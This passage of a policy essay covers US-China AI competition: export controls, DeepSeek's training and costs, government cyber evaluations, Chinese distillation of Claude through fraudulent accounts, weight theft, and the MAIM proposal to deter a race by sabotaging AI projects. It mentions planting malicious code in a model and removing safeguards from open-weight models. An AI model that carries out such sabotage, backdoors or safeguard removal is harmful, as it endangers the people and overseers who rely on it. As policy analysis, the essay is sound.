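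The Match Act addresses what may be the largest gap in the controls. A House inquiry found that Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading makers of chipmaking tools in 2024. This was 66% more than in 2022, when many of the restrictions began, according to BusinessLIVE's *China bought nearly $40bn in chip gear despite Western curbs* (2025). Dutch and Japanese companies could sell to some Chinese factories that were off limits to American companies. Much of the equipment makes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, but it also helps China learn to make better ones.

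### What the controls have done to China's computing power

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and that China had about 15%. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies had become more secretive, so the true Chinese share could be quite different. The figures also count computers by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

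If these shares are roughly right, China has a fifth as much computing power as the United States. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth of the compute would be about a year behind if nothing else mattered. Chinese models lag by less than that, an average of seven months on Epoch's index. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently or learning from American models. The controls are not responsible for the whole gap in compute, since American companies also spend far more.

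Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace those blocked by the export controls. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Some of Huawei's chips contain parts that TSMC made for an intermediary without knowing that the real customer was Huawei.

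Huawei's 910C scores about 12,500, so the 879,868 approved H200s would have a combined score five and a half times that of 200,000 Huawei chips and nearly twice that of 600,000. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered everything the bureau approved in those six months, they would have added more to China's computing power than Huawei could in a year.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of computing power to research.

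Chinese companies' behavior supports what these two men said, though developers who are behind have an obvious reason to blame a shortage of chips. When the Megaspeed inquiry made new restrictions likely, Chinese AI companies hurried to rent more Nvidia chips abroad, Reuters reported in November. Companies with enough good chips at home would have had little reason to do that. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though not enough to stop them from producing strong models.

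### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025. He argued that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and had given Chinese competitors the motivation and government support to develop faster. He would rather have Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, so that the world's AI runs on American technology. Sales to China would also help pay for Nvidia's research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument that July, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

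This strategy is reasonable when the customer is willing to depend on the product, but the Chinese government has wanted its own chip industry since long before 2022. It set targets for domestic chips in 2015 and invested more after the American restrictions began, including 344 billion yuan for a third state chip fund in 2024. American sales might slow this effort but are unlikely to end it.

Huawei can probably sell every AI chip it makes, so American chips would mostly add to China's total. American companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers in a period when Huawei hoped to make 600,000 a year. If Huawei's factories catch up with demand, each H200 sold in China could instead take a sale from Huawei and leave it with less money for its next chip.

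On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its technology for tracking the location of advanced chips. It also signalled that it was open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries. The Standard calls this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, notes that Huang was about to testify before Congress that week.

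Limits on direct sales to China would now cost Nvidia little, since it said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. It has more to lose in Southeast Asia. In July it had warned that restrictions on shipments there could have "a material impact on our business". Tracking may be partly an attempt to keep those customers by showing that their chips stay where they are supposed to. (Governments could also use tracking to check an agreement on AI.)

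### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters and opponents of the controls could agree on most of these facts and still disagree about the policy, because they expect powerful AI at different times. Suppose the controls keep China a year behind for now but lead it to make its own first-rate chips by 2032 instead of 2037. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 would consider this a good trade, while someone who expects it in 2040 would think the United States had given up its influence over China's chip supply years before that influence was most needed.

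Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use the extra time the controls provide to make AI safer. If American companies instead keep developing AI at full speed, the controls affect who reaches superintelligence first but do little to make it safer.

The controls may also make a race more likely. In September 2022, shortly before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Mast as saying "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" when he promoted the act. Chinese officials treat the controls as hostile acts. After the November rule, the foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised "necessary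 measures", according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

If export controls increase Chinese enmity, that could cancel out the benefit of a longer American lead. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its rival's enmity, so controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. If controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled Chinese enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

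Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, and Beijing already resented American power before 2022. But the reversals make this problem worse. Chinese companies cannot rely on American chips that Washington might ban again within months, so they have little reason to stop buying from Huawei even when sales are open. Those sales also reduce the lead that the bans created. A steady policy of either bans or open sales would probably have worked better than switching between them.

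### Chips for the Gulf monarchies

The administration agreed to send large numbers of the best chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia while it argued over China. When Trump visited both countries in May 2025, he and the Emirati president announced plans for the state-linked company G42 to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would have let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced it would buy 18,000 Blackwell chips initially and several hundred thousand over five years.

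In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. In July 2026 it further loosened export controls on the Emirates. Kessler defended that decision at the same hearing where he answered questions about the H200.

The Gulf states offer money, land and cheap energy, and American companies expect to run much of the capacity. If the United States refused to sell, both countries might turn to Huawei, at least once it had chips to spare. G42 has already given up Huawei equipment to get American technology. Chips or computing power could also reach China through the Gulf. The November rule partly addresses this risk, because its limit on serving Chinese companies applies to data centres everywhere.

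But neither monarchy lets its people choose their government, and both jail critics. They are the kind of undemocratic country with large data centres that Amodei worries about. Even a small part of these orders would be enough for mass surveillance. If reading the messages of a billion people would take 5,800 chips, reading those of the Emirates' roughly 11 million residents would take about 64.

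American inspectors could check that the chips stay in Abu Dhabi and that Chinese companies don't use too many of them. Those checks would not stop the Emirati government from using its share of the chips against its own residents. The Gulf deals are easier to defend as a way to beat China than as a way to keep powerful AI from authoritarian governments.

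## DeepSeek and how followers catch up

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 the following month. The models came close to the best American ones, even though American export controls had been in place for more than two years. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, and it published the weights of both models for anyone to use. The episode showed how cheaply a company can catch up, partly by using what the leaders have already learned.

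### How V3 and R1 work

V3 is cheap to train partly because of its *mixture of experts* design. An ordinary language model uses all its weights, or parameters, for every token. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called "experts", and a router picks eight of them for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, or about one in 18. This saves a lot of arithmetic, though the computer still has to keep all 671 billion in memory. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

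DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 a lot more training. It first trained a version called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must run correctly. DeepSeek rewarded the model for right answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods. It gave the model no human examples of reasoning to copy.

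The model tries each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so the problems need to be near the limit of what it can do.

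R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then made R1. The company first trained a model on thousands of readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on selected good answers, including answers to ordinary requests, and finished with a round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

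### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of hours that DeepSeek used its Nvidia H800 chips, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on how to respond | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
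| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, failed runs, the price of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips, and the later work on R1, so it isn't comparable to an American company's whole research budget.

The number is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was well engineered, and its training fit the same formulas as other models.

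### Two readings of DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. According to Just Security, people widely called R1's release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's success challenged the belief that advanced models need ever more computing power and started a debate about whether export controls had failed. If a company without the best chips could get this close to the leading models, perhaps the controls had only made it more efficient.

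Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that same January, he called the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. He argued that developers keep finding cheaper ways to train models and spend the savings on better ones, so an efficient DeepSeek would gain even more from extra chips. He also said that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*.

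He said training his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, a model that cost $30 million would cost about $9 million ten months later. On that assumption, DeepSeek beat the trend, but not by a huge margin.

Amodei has a stake in this because he competes with DeepSeek, but he seems right that efficiency and chips add to each other. V3 is also poor evidence about strict controls, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 and A800 to China until the 2023 rule. But his argument offers little reassurance about the American lead, because if normal progress lets a follower match a ten-month-old model for a fraction of the price, the leader has to keep spending just to stay ten months ahead.

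### What independent tests found

DeepSeek's next big release, V4, came out in spring 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives some of the centre's results as the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
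|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (public, science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (non-public, software) | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4 did well on public tests and much worse on tests that DeepSeek could not have practised on. This may mean that DeepSeek trained for the public tests, deliberately or not. But the public tests are also easier, and almost any good model now scores over 90% on them. On the centre's combined scale, if tasks were hard enough that V4 solved half of them, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93%.

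However, V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where the centre could compare them. When the centre first tested DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, it found them behind on both cost and performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Other Chinese companies soon overtook DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, released in June, as probably the best open-weight model at the time and roughly equal to an American model from six months earlier. In cyber tasks it was only four months behind. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers in a blind test preferred it to every leading American model for building website interfaces. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) makes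 a much broader claim than that result.

A week later, British and American government testers found a large gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

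The gap may be smaller for a real attacker. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets the versions with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, the next version after GLM-5.2, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

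The American centre is hardly neutral, since its duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But it settled on its tests of V4 before seeing the results, and its estimate of an eight-month lag is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months.

### Research, open weights and people

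Much of what DeepSeek needed was already public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design to Google's work in 2020, a French model from January 2024 and a paper DeepSeek published the same month.

Even when a leader doesn't publish its method, a follower can learn that an approach works and avoid spending money on ones that don't. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, although it may well have been working on the same approach before o1 came out. DeepSeek published its method, so American companies could learn from it too.

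A company can skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it. *Assembly of Experts* describes how to combine parts of DeepSeek's published models into new ones without training them from scratch. Open weights help weaker companies catch up with the best open models, most of which are now Chinese. Chinese companies can't get the best American models this way, because American companies keep those closed.

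People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Someone who remembers which of ten approaches failed can save a new employer months of work without copying any documents. It is hard to measure how much China has gained this way, but the country also has many researchers of its own. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

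### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many thousands of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. The developer needs no access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Training a weak model on a stronger model's answers is useful because good examples are hard to find. If the weak model can solve a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning would need about 1,000 attempts to find one success to learn from. A stronger model that solves such problems half the time can supply a success in about two attempts.

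In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers. The grades would provide training rewards for problems that a computer cannot check. Earlier that month OpenAI had told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work.

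The numbers then grew quickly. In June eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reported on a letter to two senators about 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. EconoTimes gives the figures that Anthropic published in September, from which the daily averages follow:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
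| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

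China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse the American companies themselves of training on others' work without permission.

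These replies do not really deny that the exchanges took place. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers, and OpenAI and the government have made similar accusations. Several Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale, but how much they gained is much less certain. R1's training included a set of about 800,000 selected answers, so tens of millions of exchanges could make a real difference. But the networks of fake accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, and one programming job can take dozens of exchanges.

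The public evidence of distillation is also stronger for some Chinese models than for others. Before V4 came out, Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have used other companies' models too. Researchers at the software company Graphistry found that GLM-5.2's answers were unusually similar to those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but DIGIT notes that this does not prove unauthorised distillation. The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI goes well beyond this evidence.

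Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because although a distiller needs chips to train on an American model's answers, the expensive work of producing those answers happens on American computers. Better defences against distillation would probably do more than export controls. Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new safeguards cut the data distillers got by 90% to 99%, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

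### Theft of weights

A thief who took a model's weights would get the whole model, including abilities that the developer keeps from customers. The American accusations of 2026 are about models' outputs, not their weights. But the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

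Even very large models are small enough to steal. If each parameter takes one byte, DeepSeek's V3 is 671 gigabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer it in an hour and a half. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take about six hours. Developers can make theft much harder by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

A stolen model would be worth much more than a set of answers, but it would be out of date within months if the thief could not develop it further. That is less reassuring if the stolen model can do AI research, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

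### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes the company's statement, and a US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

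The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details, so it is unclear whether distillation was the reason. The order was a poor defence against distillation, because companies that already use thousands of fake accounts would presumably lie about their nationality too. It could stop them only by shutting out everyone else. It also gave customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. GLM-5.2 came out within days, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive.

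### Why speed does not turn fully into lead

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so the American advance also gave MiniMax a better model to copy.

A simple model shows how copying affects a race. Suppose the leader gains two points of capability a month, while the follower gains one point from its own research plus a tenth of the gap between them by copying. The gap settles at ten points, because the follower then also gains two points a month (1 + 0.1 × 10). The table shows how the lead changes if the leader doubles its speed or halves the rate of copying. The last column shows how long the leader could then stop work before the follower caught up.

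| | Lead in points | Lead in months | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 7 months |
| Leader goes twice as fast | 30 | 7.5 | 14 months |
| Follower copies half as fast | 20 | 10 | 14 months |

Doubling the leader's speed makes its lead in months only 50% longer. If the follower did no research of its own, the lead would be ten months at any speed. Halving the follower's copying allows as long a pause as doubling the leader's speed, and it leaves safety researchers twice as much time with each generation of models as the higher speed would. A country that wants a lead so that it can use the time for safety should therefore work on security before speed.

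The numbers are invented, and someone who wants a decisive advantage could point out that racing gives the largest gap in points. If the leader suddenly speeds up, the gap also widens further at first because copying takes months, so a fast enough intelligence explosion might be over before the follower could benefit. A leader could also keep its best model from customers, which would end distillation of that model. But it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one, and a spy could still steal the weights.

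## The proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race and then offer China a deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would not wait that long. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees the rival nearing a decisive advantage. If each country can do this to the other, neither can safely bid for dominance.

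They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating attack in return. MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do. Someone who believes the prediction could still reject the other part, which is advice to keep AI projects open to sabotage so that the great powers develop superintelligence slowly and together.

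### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. That explosion would threaten China whether or not the United States kept control of it, so Beijing would have a reason to stop an American recursion even if it trusted American intentions.

A state could stop a rival's project by increasingly drastic means:

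1. It spies on the project.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres.
4. It destroys data centres with missiles or drones.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know whether the milder methods will work.

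To keep this from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Finally, they want countries to accept inspections and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival feels it must attack before the work is finished.

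That last condition conflicts with most advice about AI security, including Aschenbrenner's. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney says that people who favour MAIM might not want American laboratories to reach the highest level of security. Chinese spies could then see what the laboratories were doing, and Chinese hackers could disrupt the work without a missile strike. But weak security also lets in criminals and smaller states, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from them.

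### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, published in April 2025, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. These are the main differences:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might let a rival dominate |
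| Evidence | Missiles in the air | Partial reports about a rival's research |
| Effect of the response | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or wrecks the project |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| Shared understanding | Decades of it | Very little so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics take the comparison too literally. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards, and they liken it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They add that whether the victim can prove who was responsible doesn't matter, because a government may decide against an expensive project if someone is likely to wreck it.

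This is a fair reply to part of the criticism. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Such a warning works only if the rival knows who sent it. An attack that looks like an equipment fault would avoid retaliation but wouldn't warn anyone. The comparison with Iran is also imperfect, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

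### Seeing the project and agreeing on a line

A deterrent threat needs a line that the other side can recognise, and a way to tell when that side has crossed it. Aschenbrenner points out that huge data centres are hard to miss. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies would learn a lot, and describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax". The history of the atomic bomb supports their view. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, documents how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concludes that key AI ideas would leak even under similar security.

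It is easier to detect an AI project than to judge how dangerous it is. Satellite photos can show a data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or designing a new model. Jason Ross Arnold makes this lack of visibility his main objection to the proposal in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software flaws. A finished model can also become much more capable when its developers add tools or further training.

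Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that a country could approach this line gradually. If AI did 60% of a laboratory's research this spring, 80% by autumn and 95% a year later, a government that wanted to stop the laboratory before 100% would have no obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats often work. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney notes that Russia has to be careful with its aircraft near NATO countries, although nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down. But both sides can recognise a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace, which is not true of a rise from 80% to 95% in a company's internal statistics.

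Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this argument is circular, since a state needs to detect a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one, and it may need inspections to detect it. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until the other side let inspectors in, but this would look like blackmail.

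He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Those are easier to see, and they leave more time to respond. But countries would also give up some benefits of advanced AI. This would be a way to keep countries from getting close to superintelligence, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope to approach it slowly.

### Whether sabotage would work

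Sabotage seems much better at delaying a project than at stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved copy. Physical damage is harder to undo but also harder to inflict on every machine. Abecassis gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Although Stuxnet was a famous success, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

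If a similar attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a project that needed six more months, and progress slowed in proportion, the project would take about three weeks longer. Destroying half the chips would add six months. The victim could use that time to repair the damage or move the work elsewhere.

In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. The results also depend on what the games' designers assume about sabotage.

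More effective sabotage is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, so that the US military would be afraid to use it. At the extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but that would be an act of war, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

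Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argue that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys. A country in that position might as well keep racing. For example, if winning is worth 100 points and both stopping and being sabotaged are worth zero, racing is still worth ten points on average when sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. The racer would be deterred only if it also stood to lose more than about 11 points by failing, through wasted money or further punishment. If sabotage succeeds only half the time, that loss would have to exceed 100 points.

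Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion. Threatening to make a project fail is usually less provocative than threatening to punish a country for attempting it. But the gains from winning the AI race are so large that the threat of a delay may not deter a country. Its rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. These effects are plausible, but they would only slow a race, which is less than the original proposal offers.

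### Threatening a nuclear power

China would have to decide whether sabotage was worth the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an official review of American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be far more provocative. Rendall and colleagues support their own doubts about such a war by citing a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on preventive attack.

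The United States could make an attack even less attractive by promising massive retaliation. According to Hatz's review, Baum and colleagues suggest that threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Such threats would protect the targets that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. Wildeford and Delaney consider them a risky but possible alternative for a country that still hopes to win.

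Norms could change, though. Hendrycks and Khoja think that trying to achieve total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that governments will come to see it that way. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression, but a government that believed it was building superintelligence only to protect itself would say the same about criticism of its project. In this security dilemma, both sides may sincerely believe they are defending themselves.

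The danger also depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon doubts that it could. Delaney gives practical reasons for similar doubts. States can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. Even a swarm of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would probably miss some, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough for terrible retaliation.

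If Fearon is right, China could keep its nuclear deterrent even if America built a superintelligence, so it would have less reason to attack American data centres, and the case for racing would be weaker. But Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues take this as a reason he discounts the threat, and they object that viruses killed people before modern medicine, when they were hard to conceive of. Leaders might also be quicker to use their deterrent in a crisis if they merely feared losing it.

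### Taiwan

Sabotage would be hardest to tell apart from ordinary war in Taiwan. A blockade of the island would stop deliveries of TSMC's chips, which could slow American AI without an attack on American soil. If export controls keep those chips from China, Beijing would also lose less when the factories stopped.

A blockade would be a poor way to stop a project about to succeed, because the project would already have most of its chips. A blockade would make more sense years earlier, but the evidence of danger would be weakest then, and Beijing would have to start a crisis over a superintelligence that might never exist.

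The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend Taiwan. Chinese leaders might hope that a blockade aimed at chips would not provoke a war, while Americans might see it as the start of an invasion. A war over Taiwan could also spread to data centres in the United States. Delaney thinks attacks on them would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting.

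### Six months from a decisive advantage

Suppose that an American company's own models do most of its AI research, and Chinese intelligence concludes that the United States is six months from a decisive advantage. The Chinese government knows where the main data centres are and has read some of the company's internal messages. But six months is only its best guess, and the true figure might be three months or two years. The company's engineers may not know either.

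Washington knows that Chinese hackers have entered the company's network, but not whether they came to spy or to prepare an attack. Private companies make many key decisions about American AI, so the White House may learn late how far the research has gone. It also doesn't know how seriously Chinese leaders take superintelligence.

The table shows one way that China might respond, and how each step could go wrong.

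| Month | What China does | How Washington might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privately demands a halt and inspections | As a bluff, since China has issued many empty "final warnings" |
| 2 | Corrupts a training run | As an ordinary fault |
| 3 | Pays criminals to cut cables and power lines | As the work of Russia, which has more reason to sabotage AI because it cannot compete |
| 4 | Openly attacks data centres and their power supply by computer | As the start of a wider war |
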